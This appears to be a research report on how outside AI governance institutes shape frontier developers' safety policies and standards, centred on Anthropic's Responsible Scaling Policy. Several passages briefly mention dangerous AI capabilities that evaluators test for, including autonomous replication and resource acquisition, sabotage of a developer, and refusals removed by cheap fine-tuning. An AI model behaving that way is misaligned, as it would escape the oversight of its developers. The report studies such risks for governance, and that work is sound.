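# How AI governance research influences frontier developers and standards bodies

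## Research organisations, AI developers and standards bodies: how ideas pass between them

AI governance research is work on how companies and governments should develop, test, oversee and regulate artificial intelligence. Much of it comes from institutes and non-profits outside the companies that train the most capable models, and those companies adopt some of the proposals in their own rules. One example is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as a commitment to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, with the framework that "inspired our approach".

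METR published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic released its policy. METR staff had already been advising Anthropic, which thanked them in the policy's text. Even with this acknowledgement, an outsider cannot easily tell what the researchers contributed, what Anthropic would have done without them, or whether their advice changed what Anthropic did or only what it wrote. The same questions apply to outside proposals that have surfaced since 2023 in other developers' policies, computer security, model testing and audits, the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and formal technical standards. Some observers think the research is making AI development safer, while others think it mainly lends credibility to companies that regulate themselves.

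### Safety frameworks and self-regulation

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Most major developers now publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These documents were originally called "responsible scaling policies" (RSPs), and Anthropic still uses that name.

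Safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them. In 2023, METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for biological weapons. Before letting anyone use the model, including its own staff, the developer would need restrictions and monitoring reliable enough to block that help. It would also need security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Without that security, it should stop developing further models with the same ability until its security was strong enough.

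All this is self-regulation, in which the company writes, applies and enforces its own rules. It can also change them. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced new capability thresholds and what its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes as a more flexible approach. METR always expected such voluntary commitments to fall short of containing the risks, but hoped that companies' experience with them would give later regulators something tested to build on. Some readers still worried that people would treat its proposal as a substitute for regulation, and a month after publication METR edited the post to reject that interpretation.

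### The research groups and their money

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a ten-year-old institute, now in London, that studies regulation, risk management and the economics of AI and trains people for careers in the field. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports spending of $11.9 million, nearly double the 2024 figure, and a full-time staff of 40. The money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a long-standing supporter and recommended a $2.8 million grant in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). Before it became an independent organisation, GovAI said that it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations.

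METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures what AI systems can do on their own and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and also has a small contract from the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees appears to be stricter than before. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had described the group as open to gifts from such employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that the gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR does accept a significant amount of free use of developers' models, both for its tests and for its everyday research and engineering.

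RAND is a much larger and older institution, a US non-profit that does policy research mostly for government. Based on the figures in RAND's *How We're Funded*, US federal agencies supplied about 71% of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year, and the private sector supplied $2.9 million, or 0.6%. Microsoft, through its Dutch arm, is the only frontier developer among the larger private clients RAND lists. RAND's AI work has a different source of funding. Researchers at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology start much of their work on their own initiative, with donors' support. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) records an earlier gift of $6 million from Open Philanthropy to RAND's technology and security work.

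The two youngest groups are harder to classify. SaferAI, which dates from 2023, works on methods and standards for managing AI risk. On its project page on Manifund, a charitable funding site, it describes its funders only as institutions and private donors from the wider AI safety field. It does not publish a full list, so readers cannot check whether any of the money comes from companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes third-party audits, in which an outside body with access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety claims. Its co-founder Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage discloses that its funders include several current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives, as well as foundations and an insurance business. No single donor provides a majority of the funding. Amazon,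 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered AVERI credits for using their models.

The support these groups disclose from developers therefore consists less of money than of free access to models. The groups also depend on some of the same philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving has backed GovAI, AVERI and RAND, and Longview Philanthropy has backed GovAI, METR and RAND, so a change of mind at either would affect several of the developers' critics at once. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, supports a separately administered fund for independent research and third-party testing. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists two of METR's donors, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, among the fund's backers.

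### The standards bodies

Standards bodies write technical standards by committee. ISO and IEC work internationally and run a joint committee on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own, JTC 21, in June 2021. It brings together people from industry, academia and civil society, and some of the standards it is drafting will help companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In the United States, NIST, a government agency, does related work.

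Ideas move through standards bodies far more slowly than through a company. Anthropic could adopt a policy on its own, before the proposal behind it was public. In May 2026, almost five years after JTC 21 began, the committee's standard on AI risk management was still a draft out for comment (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). A finished standard reaches further, though, because any company selling in the market may have reason to follow it, even one that never consulted a researcher.

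### Six routes

Private advice is probably the most common route and the hardest to trace. GovAI reports that its researchers commented on developers' safety frameworks in 2025, but it doesn't name the companies or say what they changed. More is public about the advice OpenAI received on gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download. OpenAI ran experiments to find out how dangerous a bad actor could make the model by training it further for harmful purposes, and asked METR and others to review them. METR made 17 recommendations, several of which concerned a single biology test. An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three tests, so the result of this one could decide whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable. According to METR's *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations and gave reasons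 for declining the others. METR can therefore show that its advice changed an experiment, which most advisers cannot, but not how much the nine recommendations mattered.

Testing is a second route, and the testers disagree about payment. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under METR's rule of accepting no money from companies. Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, asks its clients for a fair market price. Apollo argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy evaluation industry should pay its evaluators, as established industries do. It refuses fees that depend on the result and any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. Apollo still has to keep its clients, while METR relies on companies' goodwill,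 which limits what it can study. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment left out the danger of a model sabotaging its own developer, partly because a convincing study might have needed much deeper collaboration with OpenAI.

People also carry ideas between organisations when they change jobs. GovAI's 2025 fellows, who spent three months on a supervised research project, have gone on to jobs at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, among other places. Someone who has spent months on the design of safety frameworks and then joins a company that has one will bring those ideas with them, without any document recording the transfer.

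Ideas are easier to trace through joint papers, though job changes complicate this. GovAI's "Infrastructure for AI Agents" (January 2025) proposed shared technical systems for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks themselves. Such systems could, for instance, trace an agent's actions to an accountable user. One of the paper's eight authors, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was working on international policy at Anthropic by that November, so a frontier developer now employs someone who helped write the proposal, whatever his post at the time.

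Researchers can criticise in public when advice fails or nobody has asked for it. SaferAI publishes ratings of developers' risk management. GovAI researchers raised concerns about clauses in some safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparable model. METR had suggested a similar clause in 2023. Its version let a cautious developer keep scaling if rivals' recklessness left no better option, provided it told its board, its employees and the authorities that scaling was no longer safe. Outside researchers disagree, so a company can find support among them for more than one policy.

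The last route is a seat on the drafting committee. James Gealy of SaferAI co-leads the European risk management standard and edits an ISO/IEC document on testing advanced language models, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. SaferAI's representatives attended the Copenhagen meeting as members of national delegations, whereas the trade unions and consumer groups had their own places. GovAI's Markus Anderljung had a comparable position as a vice-chair for the European code of practice for AI models, which is not a formal standard. Researchers have also begun to write standards without a standards body. METR has contributed to two of these, STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. STREAM covers how developers report tests for chemical and biological dangers. AEF-1, which AVERI staff also helped to write, is the first standard from an association of AI evaluators.

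### How external is an external researcher?

Institutes and companies have so much contact that "external" research is often only partly external. Donors paid for RAND's (2024) report on protecting model weights from theft, and no developer commissioned it. Five of its six authors worked at RAND and the sixth at Pattern Labs, a security firm. But the main evidence for its recommendations came from interviews with 32 experts, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier developers and four more had previously worked at such companies. Input from developers' staff very likely made the advice better, since few outsiders know how these companies store their models. It also means that the report's later appearance in company policy would not prove that the ideas had started outside the companies.

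People move in both directions between research organisations and AI developers, which makes the two harder to separate. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI and then went to DeepMind, and for a time he chaired GovAI's advisory board while heading long-term AI strategy and governance at the company. GovAI acknowledged the problem and asked anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the relevant decisions. He was no longer on the board listed in GovAI's 2025 report. Brundage went the other way, from OpenAI to AVERI. He considers his time at OpenAI an asset to AVERI, whose central argument is that companies should not "check their own homework". SaferAI takes advice from Cornelia Kutterer, who once ran Microsoft's EU government affairs. METR has the strictest funding rules of these organisations, but it still has to hire from the same pool as the developers and compete with their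 salaries. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave its free access to models as an example.

Funding is the most visible of these ties, but it may not be the most important. METR received no company funding for its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, yet in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it asked people not to call that work an audit. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally promised that the companies would consider those findings when deciding whether to release the models.

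## How influence on a company or a standard can be shown

If METR's confidential findings on GPT-4 and Claude changed either company's plans, the public would not know. Influence is just as easy to overstate, because a research group can take credit for a safeguard it proposed even though the company had already decided to adopt it. Political scientists and professional evaluators of aid, health and advocacy programmes have long dealt with the same problems, and their methods apply fairly well to AI companies.

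### Four questions

A claim that outside research influenced a company or a standards body breaks down into four questions:

1. Did someone outside state the idea before the company or committee adopted it?
2. Is there a documented route between them, such as a review, a shared author or a seat on the drafting committee?
3. Does the adopted text carry distinctive features of the research?
4. Did the company then do something it would not otherwise have done, or do it earlier or better?

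Publication dates are a poor guide to the first question, because a company may hear an idea in private before its authors publish it, as Anthropic did with responsible scaling policies. The idea may also predate both the company and the researchers. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its researchers argued in 2024 that AI developers should write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. They also pointed out that other safety-critical industries already used them. A developer that starts writing safety cases could have learned of them from GovAI or from an engineer it hired from one of those industries.

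The fourth question is the hardest because it depends on what would have happened without the research. Suppose a company copies a capability threshold word for word from a paper, after a documented meeting with its authors, but the threshold is so high that no model reaches it for years. The answer to the first three questions would be yes, but nobody at the company would yet have done anything differently.

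### Process tracing

Process tracing means searching within a single case for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. *Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett, 2014) describes four tests that such evidence can provide, in a scheme that goes back to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

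A *straw in the wind* is weak evidence for or against an explanation, such as a company's policy staff having attended a workshop where researchers presented the idea. An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to remain plausible, but passing proves little. For example, if the company had fixed its text before anyone there could have encountered the idea, the research did not shape that text. Finding a *smoking gun* strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find one weakens it only slightly. An example is a dated internal email in which the policy lead pastes a paper's proposal into the draft. A *doubly decisive* test supports one explanation and rules out the others. Outsiders almost never see the evidence this requires, such as a full drafting history in which the company rejects a clause, receives the researchers' memo and reverses its decision for the reasons they gave.

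Bennett earlier described passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking gun test as sufficient. He dropped the words "necessary" and "sufficient" because no evidence makes an explanation certain or impossible. The strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. In his example of a smoking gun, an investigator starts out 40% confident. The evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false, which gives a ratio of four. Finding it raises confidence to 73%, and not finding it lowers confidence only to 36%.

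Confidentiality agreements keep most internal emails at AI companies private, so an outsider who finds none showing that research influenced a decision has learned very little. The agreements also hide evidence against influence, such as a company draft that contained the idea before the research was published.

Process tracing can therefore support a claim that researchers' advice led to a particular clause, but it cannot measure how large the benefit was. According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), the method explains how and why a cause had its effect but does not estimate the net effect of an intervention.

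### Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting

Evaluators often have to assess programmes that are one influence among many and cannot be tested by experiment. John Mayne developed contribution analysis for such programmes and set out its steps in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001). The evaluator first writes down a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the programme should produce its result. For a safety proposal, the steps might be that researchers publish it, a company's staff read it, they write it into policy, and the policy governs a decision about a model. The evaluator then gathers evidence for each step and for other possible influences, drafts a claim about the programme's contribution, looks for more evidence where the claim is weakest, and revises it.

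The method is useful here because it shows which links in a causal chain lack evidence. Researchers can usually document the first link, and sometimes the third, but seldom the last. The method also takes a lot of work, and *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) quotes two practitioners who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues".

Nielsen and Lemire report that Mayne explicitly said his method "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument". He thought it impossible to isolate one programme from everything around it in a complex setting. In *Making causal claims* (2012), he instead looked for a contributory cause, meaning a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to bring about the result. Research might be such a part, alongside a worried chief executive and a regulator's questions. But a different package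 might have brought about the same result without the research, so identifying a contributory cause does not settle the fourth question. The test can also become too easy to meet. A commentary on Mayne's brief quotes another evaluator, Michael Patton, who warned that contribution is such a weak criterion that "a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely".

In outcome harvesting, an evaluator collects changes that have already happened and works backwards to find out whether and how a given organisation contributed. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) defines an outcome as a change in what someone does, including their policies and practices, so a rise in awareness doesn't count unless behaviour also changes. The method can be used on a large scale. In 2011, three evaluators used it to collect 653 outcomes from 61 organisations that had received grants from a United Nations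 fund to end violence against women.

In an example from Wilson-Grau and Britt, a draft entry described a women's rights report as the "source of information and inspiration" for a new charitable fund. In the margin, the evaluator asked who had created the fund, when and where, and whether the report's publishers had done "something more active" to bring it about. The same questions apply to Anthropic's statement that ARC Evals' framework "inspired our approach". Outcome harvesting would only collect claims if it stopped there, so before accepting an entry, the evaluator also checks it with people who know about the change but do not work for the organisation claiming credit.

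### Comparing texts

Shared wording is a more direct way to follow an idea. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) used software to find passages that recur from one bill to another in the US Congress. Few bills become law, but those that do often carry language from bills that failed. Their summary, *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* (2015), gives the extreme case of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform. The bill began as seven pages on mortgage subsidies for service personnel and ended at over 900 pages, so tracing it by its number would miss most of what mattered. A thesis on think tanks, *Using Ideas As My Maps*, is closer to the subject of this report because it used the method to trace ideas from testimony in congressional hearings into bills.

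Matching wording can show that one text draws on another, as in GovAI's own annual reports. The 2024 report calls designing a good safety framework "a considerable challenge" that "will likely warrant significant scientific study", and GovAI used the same words a year later. Two writers are unlikely to have written that sentence independently, so the later passage almost certainly comes from the earlier one. The match doesn't show whether anyone did the scientific study.

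The best features to look for when comparing research with a company's policy or a standard are arbitrary ones, such as a peculiar number, an unusual order of items or a copied mistake. Two groups working on the same problem may both decide that developers should test models before release, but they are unlikely to choose the same eleven categories in the same order. Even if they do, both may have copied a third document. A general resemblance is much weaker evidence. The White House Accord of September 2026 resembles earlier proposals for outside audits, but that doesn't show that they led to it. The lack of a match is weak evidence too, especially for formal standards, because committees redraft the material they use. Text comparison is most useful for the third question and can't answer the fourth.

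### From citations to costly decisions

Evidence of influence in AI governance includes, roughly from weakest to strongest, citations, acknowledgements, shared wording, insider testimony, internal documents and decisions that required the organization to give something up. The order does not always hold, though, and a number copied from a paper can be stronger evidence than an insider's vague recollection.

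Citations are imperfect evidence of influence, because a document can cite research that did not shape it and omit research that did. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, a study that tracked citations of health research in policy documents, did not try to measure how far each article had shaped the document citing it. It also cautioned that policymakers do not always cite the research they use. The context of a citation helps a little. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, examined where and how childhood obesity policies in New South Wales cited research, instead of just counting the references. A citation beside the clause in question is stronger evidence than one in a list of further reading. Sometimes a citation should even lower confidence that the research had influence, because, as Bennett points out, evidence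 that fits one explanation may fit a rival better. For example, if companies that only want to look responsible cite respected institutes more freely than companies that have taken the institutes' advice, a citation is evidence against influence.

An acknowledgement names the people involved and often their role, so it shows how research could have reached a company. But thanking people is easy and makes a policy look better reviewed, so a company may thank a reviewer even after rejecting every suggestion. Wording shared between a paper and a policy or standard is less likely to be a coincidence, although it only proves that someone copied a text.

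Insiders can explain a company's reasons, which documents usually leave out, but their memories fade and they have interests of their own. Someone who helped design a policy will naturally think it mattered, while someone who resigned in protest may think it never did. Holden Karnofsky, for example, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later joined Anthropic. He is well placed to say how much the idea mattered, but he has an obvious stake in the answer.

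Internal documents have the advantage that people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out, but they still wrote for an audience. An employee who wants a safeguard may credit it to a famous institute to help persuade a manager. Companies also choose which documents to release, unless a court orders disclosure.

A decision that hurts a company commercially, such as delaying a release or turning down revenue, is the best evidence that its conduct has changed. But the company may misstate its reason, for example by presenting a delay as caution when the model wasn't ready. The decision also doesn't show where the policy came from. A convincing case for influence needs such a decision, some evidence of the policy's origin, and a reason to think the two are connected.

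### A worked example in odds

In a hypothetical example, a research institute proposes repeating a safety test every three months, and a company adopts the rule a year later. Before looking at the evidence, an observer puts the chance that the proposal influenced the company at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, because other groups had suggested something similar.

The company's policy cites the proposal. The observer thinks such a citation is twice as likely with real influence as without it, so the odds double to 6 to 7, a probability of 46%. Then a former employee says the proposal was the reason for the rule. The observer judges that testimony five times as likely if the influence was real, so the odds become 30 to 7, or 81%.

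Multiplying in this way is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the employee had no part in the decision and inferred the influence from the citation, the testimony adds nothing and the probability stays at 46%. Partial overlap is more common. For example, the employee may have written the citation, and someone who chose to cite a proposal will tend to credit it later whether or not it had any influence. Given the citation, the observer might then put the chance of such testimony at 60% if the influence was real and 40% if it was not. The ratio falls from 5 to 1.5, which makes the odds 9 to 7 and the probability 56%.

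The starting figure matters as well:

| Probability before any evidence | After the citation | After independent testimony | After overlapping testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 25% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 75% |

The institute's director and a sceptic could accept the same two pieces of evidence and still disagree, because the director began by putting the probability of influence at 50% and the sceptic at 10%. More evidence would bring them closer, even if each piece were weak. Four independent pieces, each one and a half times as likely if the research had influence as if it had none, would together multiply the odds of influence by about five. But independent evidence is scarce in AI governance, where the adviser, the co-author and the witness may all be friends, or the same person.

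Some methodologists object that such figures are falsely precise. Nobody has measured how often companies cite research that did not influence them, so the ratio of two is a guess. Bennett answers that anyone who draws a conclusion has already made such guesses, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. Writing them down also helps researchers notice their own overconfidence, which is probably its main use in studying AI companies. Someone who moves from 40% to 95% confidence has implicitly treated the evidence as more than 28 times as likely if their explanation is true than if it is false, which few citations or interviews could justify. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, combined this reasoning with contribution analysis in a method called contribution tracing, and applied it to a campaign for universal health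 care in Ghana.

### Interested witnesses and missing failures

The people who know most about an organisation's influence usually work there. Wilson-Grau and Britt regard them as the best informants, but note that they have a vested interest in having achieved what they intended, and find that they are less likely to remember and report harmful results. Self-reports also vary widely. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, a review of studies of research impact, includes one survey in which 73% of researchers claimed an effect on policy and a survey of Asthma UK-funded work in which 13% did. The programmes differed, so some of that gap may be real, but the surveys recorded researchers' own claims, and policymakers might have answered differently.

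GovAI's annual reports have the same weakness. For 2024, GovAI wrote that leading AI companies had drawn on its researchers' work and expertise for their voluntary safety frameworks, and that it had given feedback to "some of these companies". It identified no clause that a company changed as a result. Its 2025 report is equally general about the feedback and mentions no advice that a company turned down. METR's account of the gpt-oss review is much more informative because it also covers the recommendations that OpenAI declined. GovAI may well have had as much influence as METR, but a reader cannot tell. GovAI also asks for donations in both reports, so it has little incentive to list failures there.

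GovAI's figures on training need similar care. In a survey reported in 2024, the average former fellow estimated that the three-month programme had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. To make these estimates, fellows had to guess how their careers would have gone without the programme. GovAI also reports that about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. But in 2025 it received 18,000 applications and hosted 81 fellows, and people selected from so many applicants would often have found good jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

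Confidentiality makes claims of influence harder to check even when everyone is honest. In February 2025 GovAI held a closed reception in Paris on the role of third parties in safety frameworks, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. People may speak more freely this way, but nobody can later trace an idea to its source. Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest publishing a version of an outcome that omits the confidential details, while still requiring evidence solid enough for someone to verify. The adviser's assurance that the advice mattered is not enough, but an independent evaluator could question a company's staff on those terms.

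Hindsight causes a different kind of error. Once a company has adopted an idea, the route from paper to policy seems more direct than it did at the time, and people forget the other proposals on the table. Methods that start from adopted ideas, such as outcome harvesting, also miss the research that companies ignored. The remedy is to start from the research. For example, an evaluator could trace what became of each of the 28 publications and working papers listed in GovAI's 2025 report. Better still, researchers could write down before publishing which company they expect to make which change, and by when.

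Some influence leaves almost no evidence. If researchers persuade a company not to release a model, there may be no announcement, new clause or model to cite. Wilson-Grau and Britt count such a decision as an outcome but admit that it is awkward to describe as a change.

### Partial influence

Influence can be a matter of degree, because a company would often have adopted an idea anyway, but later or in a worse form. In the worked example, suppose the invented company began its three-monthly tests in March because of the institute's proposal, and would otherwise have begun them in September, after a rival did. The proposal then brought the tests forward by six months, and how much that matters depends on what happened in between. The earlier start mattered a good deal if the company released a powerful model in June and a test led it to fix a serious fault first, but it made no practical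 difference if the company released nothing and changed nothing during those months.

Research can affect the form of a company's commitment more than its timing. Without the research, the company might have promised only to test "regularly", and the researchers might have contributed the fixed interval or a rule that someone outside the product team reviews the results. Comparing the texts can identify such details, and the company's earlier drafts, if available, would show what it had previously planned.

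Estimating the delay is harder. Comparing the company with similar ones that received no advice is difficult because frontier developers are few, they copy one another, and the same institutes advise several of them. Much of the advice is also private, so an outsider cannot tell which companies received it. Nielsen and Lemire describe attempts by Mayne and others to score the relative importance of different causes, but these scores still depend on someone's judgement of the case.

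Partial influence can also be harmful. A company might adopt a weak version of a proposal early, and its announcement might persuade a regulator that no stronger rule is necessary. The research would then have led to an earlier but weaker safeguard. Three of the four questions would still have favourable answers, because the researchers had the idea first, the route is on record and the wording matches.

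## Responsible scaling policies: from an outside proposal to Anthropic's rules

The earliest public sign of Anthropic's policy is in the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*, dated 8 March 2023. Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" in the near future to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. Anthropic published the policy on 19 September, and METR published its proposal on 26 September. From these dates alone, it would appear that Anthropic had the idea and METR wrote up a general version afterwards.

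### Private work before the first policy

METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), had been working on the idea for months. Chris Painter, who led METR's policy team, recalls in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) that METR formulated the original request to companies in early 2023, with input from the researcher Paul Christiano and other advisers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

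In the first version of its policy, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of proposals then emerging from the British, EU and US governments. When METR later published the framework, the first footnote cited a British minister and a California state senator who had already discussed responsible scaling.

METR's framework therefore existed before Anthropic's policy, but it is unclear whether it also existed before Anthropic's March statement, since "early 2023" could mean January or April. ARC Evals and Anthropic worked together on tests of Claude that year, so the March statement may reflect METR's thinking. Anthropic may also have reached the idea alone, or the two may have developed it together.

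The March statement is the most important evidence of what Anthropic would have done without METR's work. By then Anthropic already planned to tie scaling to a capability threshold and to say so publicly. If METR had dropped the project the next day, Anthropic would probably still have published some policy of this kind, perhaps later or in vaguer terms. METR's work between March and September could have changed the policy's timing and content, and the effect on content is much easier to check.

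### METR's proposal beside Anthropic's text

METR wanted a policy to cover five things. The developer should name the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe (limits), the safeguards needed to contain the danger (protections) and the procedure for catching early warning signs (evaluation). It should be ready to pause scaling if its safeguards became inadequate (response). It should let outsiders check that it was following the policy, and should not change the policy hastily or secretly (accountability).

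METR thought that people who disagreed about AI's dangers could still agree on such a policy. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon gets a promise to stop when they appear, and someone who finds the worry premature loses little if they don't appear. The argument depends on tests that catch real dangers without constant false alarms, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. *ARC Evals*, a forum copy of METR's text from before its October 2023 edit, is more confident and calls these policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes.

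Anthropic's policy covers all five components, but two groups thinking carefully about the problem might both have arrived at such a list. Anthropic's choice of what to test for is better evidence of METR's influence. METR specialised in "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. Anthropic made early signs of this ability one of two triggers for stricter safeguards. It set the trigger at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks and developed the tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. Few companies would have picked that danger and that way of measuring it without METR.

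Other features of Anthropic's policy have no counterpart in METR's post. Anthropic arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level up.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned the replication trigger into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the abilities it had listed did not justify ASL-3 after all. METR's thinking had changed too. Painter said in early 2025 that he had come to worry more about AI systems that automate AI research, and Anthropic had added a threshold for that in the October 2024 revision. The replication trigger had been the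 clearest sign of METR's influence on the policy, and it was dropped after 13 months, apparently without much disagreement.

### One threshold, from test to safeguard

The other ASL-3 trigger covered biological weapons and similar misuse. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

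Testers had to assess the model's knowledge even on topics where it refused to answer. A thief could cheaply remove the trained refusals, so the definition included anything a model could do after further training costing less than 1% of the original training.

Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. To get a warning before a model became dangerous, Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If danger begins at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that narrowly avoids triggering them at 99 units would be tested again by 396, which is still below 600.

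If a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the test was too sensitive, Anthropic could resume after writing a better one and updating the policy. If the model was close to the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic could not resume training until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its chief executive and head of security would help decide whether to delete them.

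The safeguards came in two sets. To keep training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing it and would make theft expensive even for states. Anthropic developed these measures in consultation with RAND researchers who wrote a report on weight security. To let anyone use the model, including its own staff, Anthropic also needed automatic detection of misuse, records of use going back at least 30 days, and a trial in which leading experts spent dozens of hours on each danger and failed to get seriously harmful help from the model.

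Anthropic's review of the first year suggests that its staff took the procedure seriously, since they recorded that one round of tests had finished three days late. It also shows that parts of the policy required more than the science could support. Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict it with confidence. It judged that these shortcomings had created minimal risk at most. The 2024 version extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue, from the available evidence, that a model was still well short of the threshold.

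### If rivals do not stop

METR suggested its clause on reckless rivals because a responsible scaling policy could backfire if only cautious companies slowed down. Before invoking the clause, a developer had to believe that the risk from others was unacceptably high and had to have exhausted every other means of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to admit that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

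The first version of Anthropic's policy set stricter conditions for such an exception. Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. It would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not obviously have met these conditions.

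This bears on a later dispute about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky writes that the policy always contained language warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He also calls the commitment to pause unilaterally "implied". The 2023 text fits neither description very well. Its emergency clause is much narrower than the one he describes, and the policy states the commitment to pause outright, in bold type. Anthropic also promises in it to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, but a reader in 2023 had good reason to think that the commitment applied whatever competitors did.

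### Karnofsky's account of what the policy changed

Karnofsky is the main source on the policy's effects inside Anthropic, but he has a stake in it. He helped design the original idea, and Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption, joined the company in January 2025 and led the work on the 2026 rewrite. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario, its chief executive. He therefore has reasons to believe both that the original idea achieved something and that the earlier version of the policy needed replacing.

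He lists three goals the policies had in 2023: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about which risks were real. He writes that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, although many people assumed it was.

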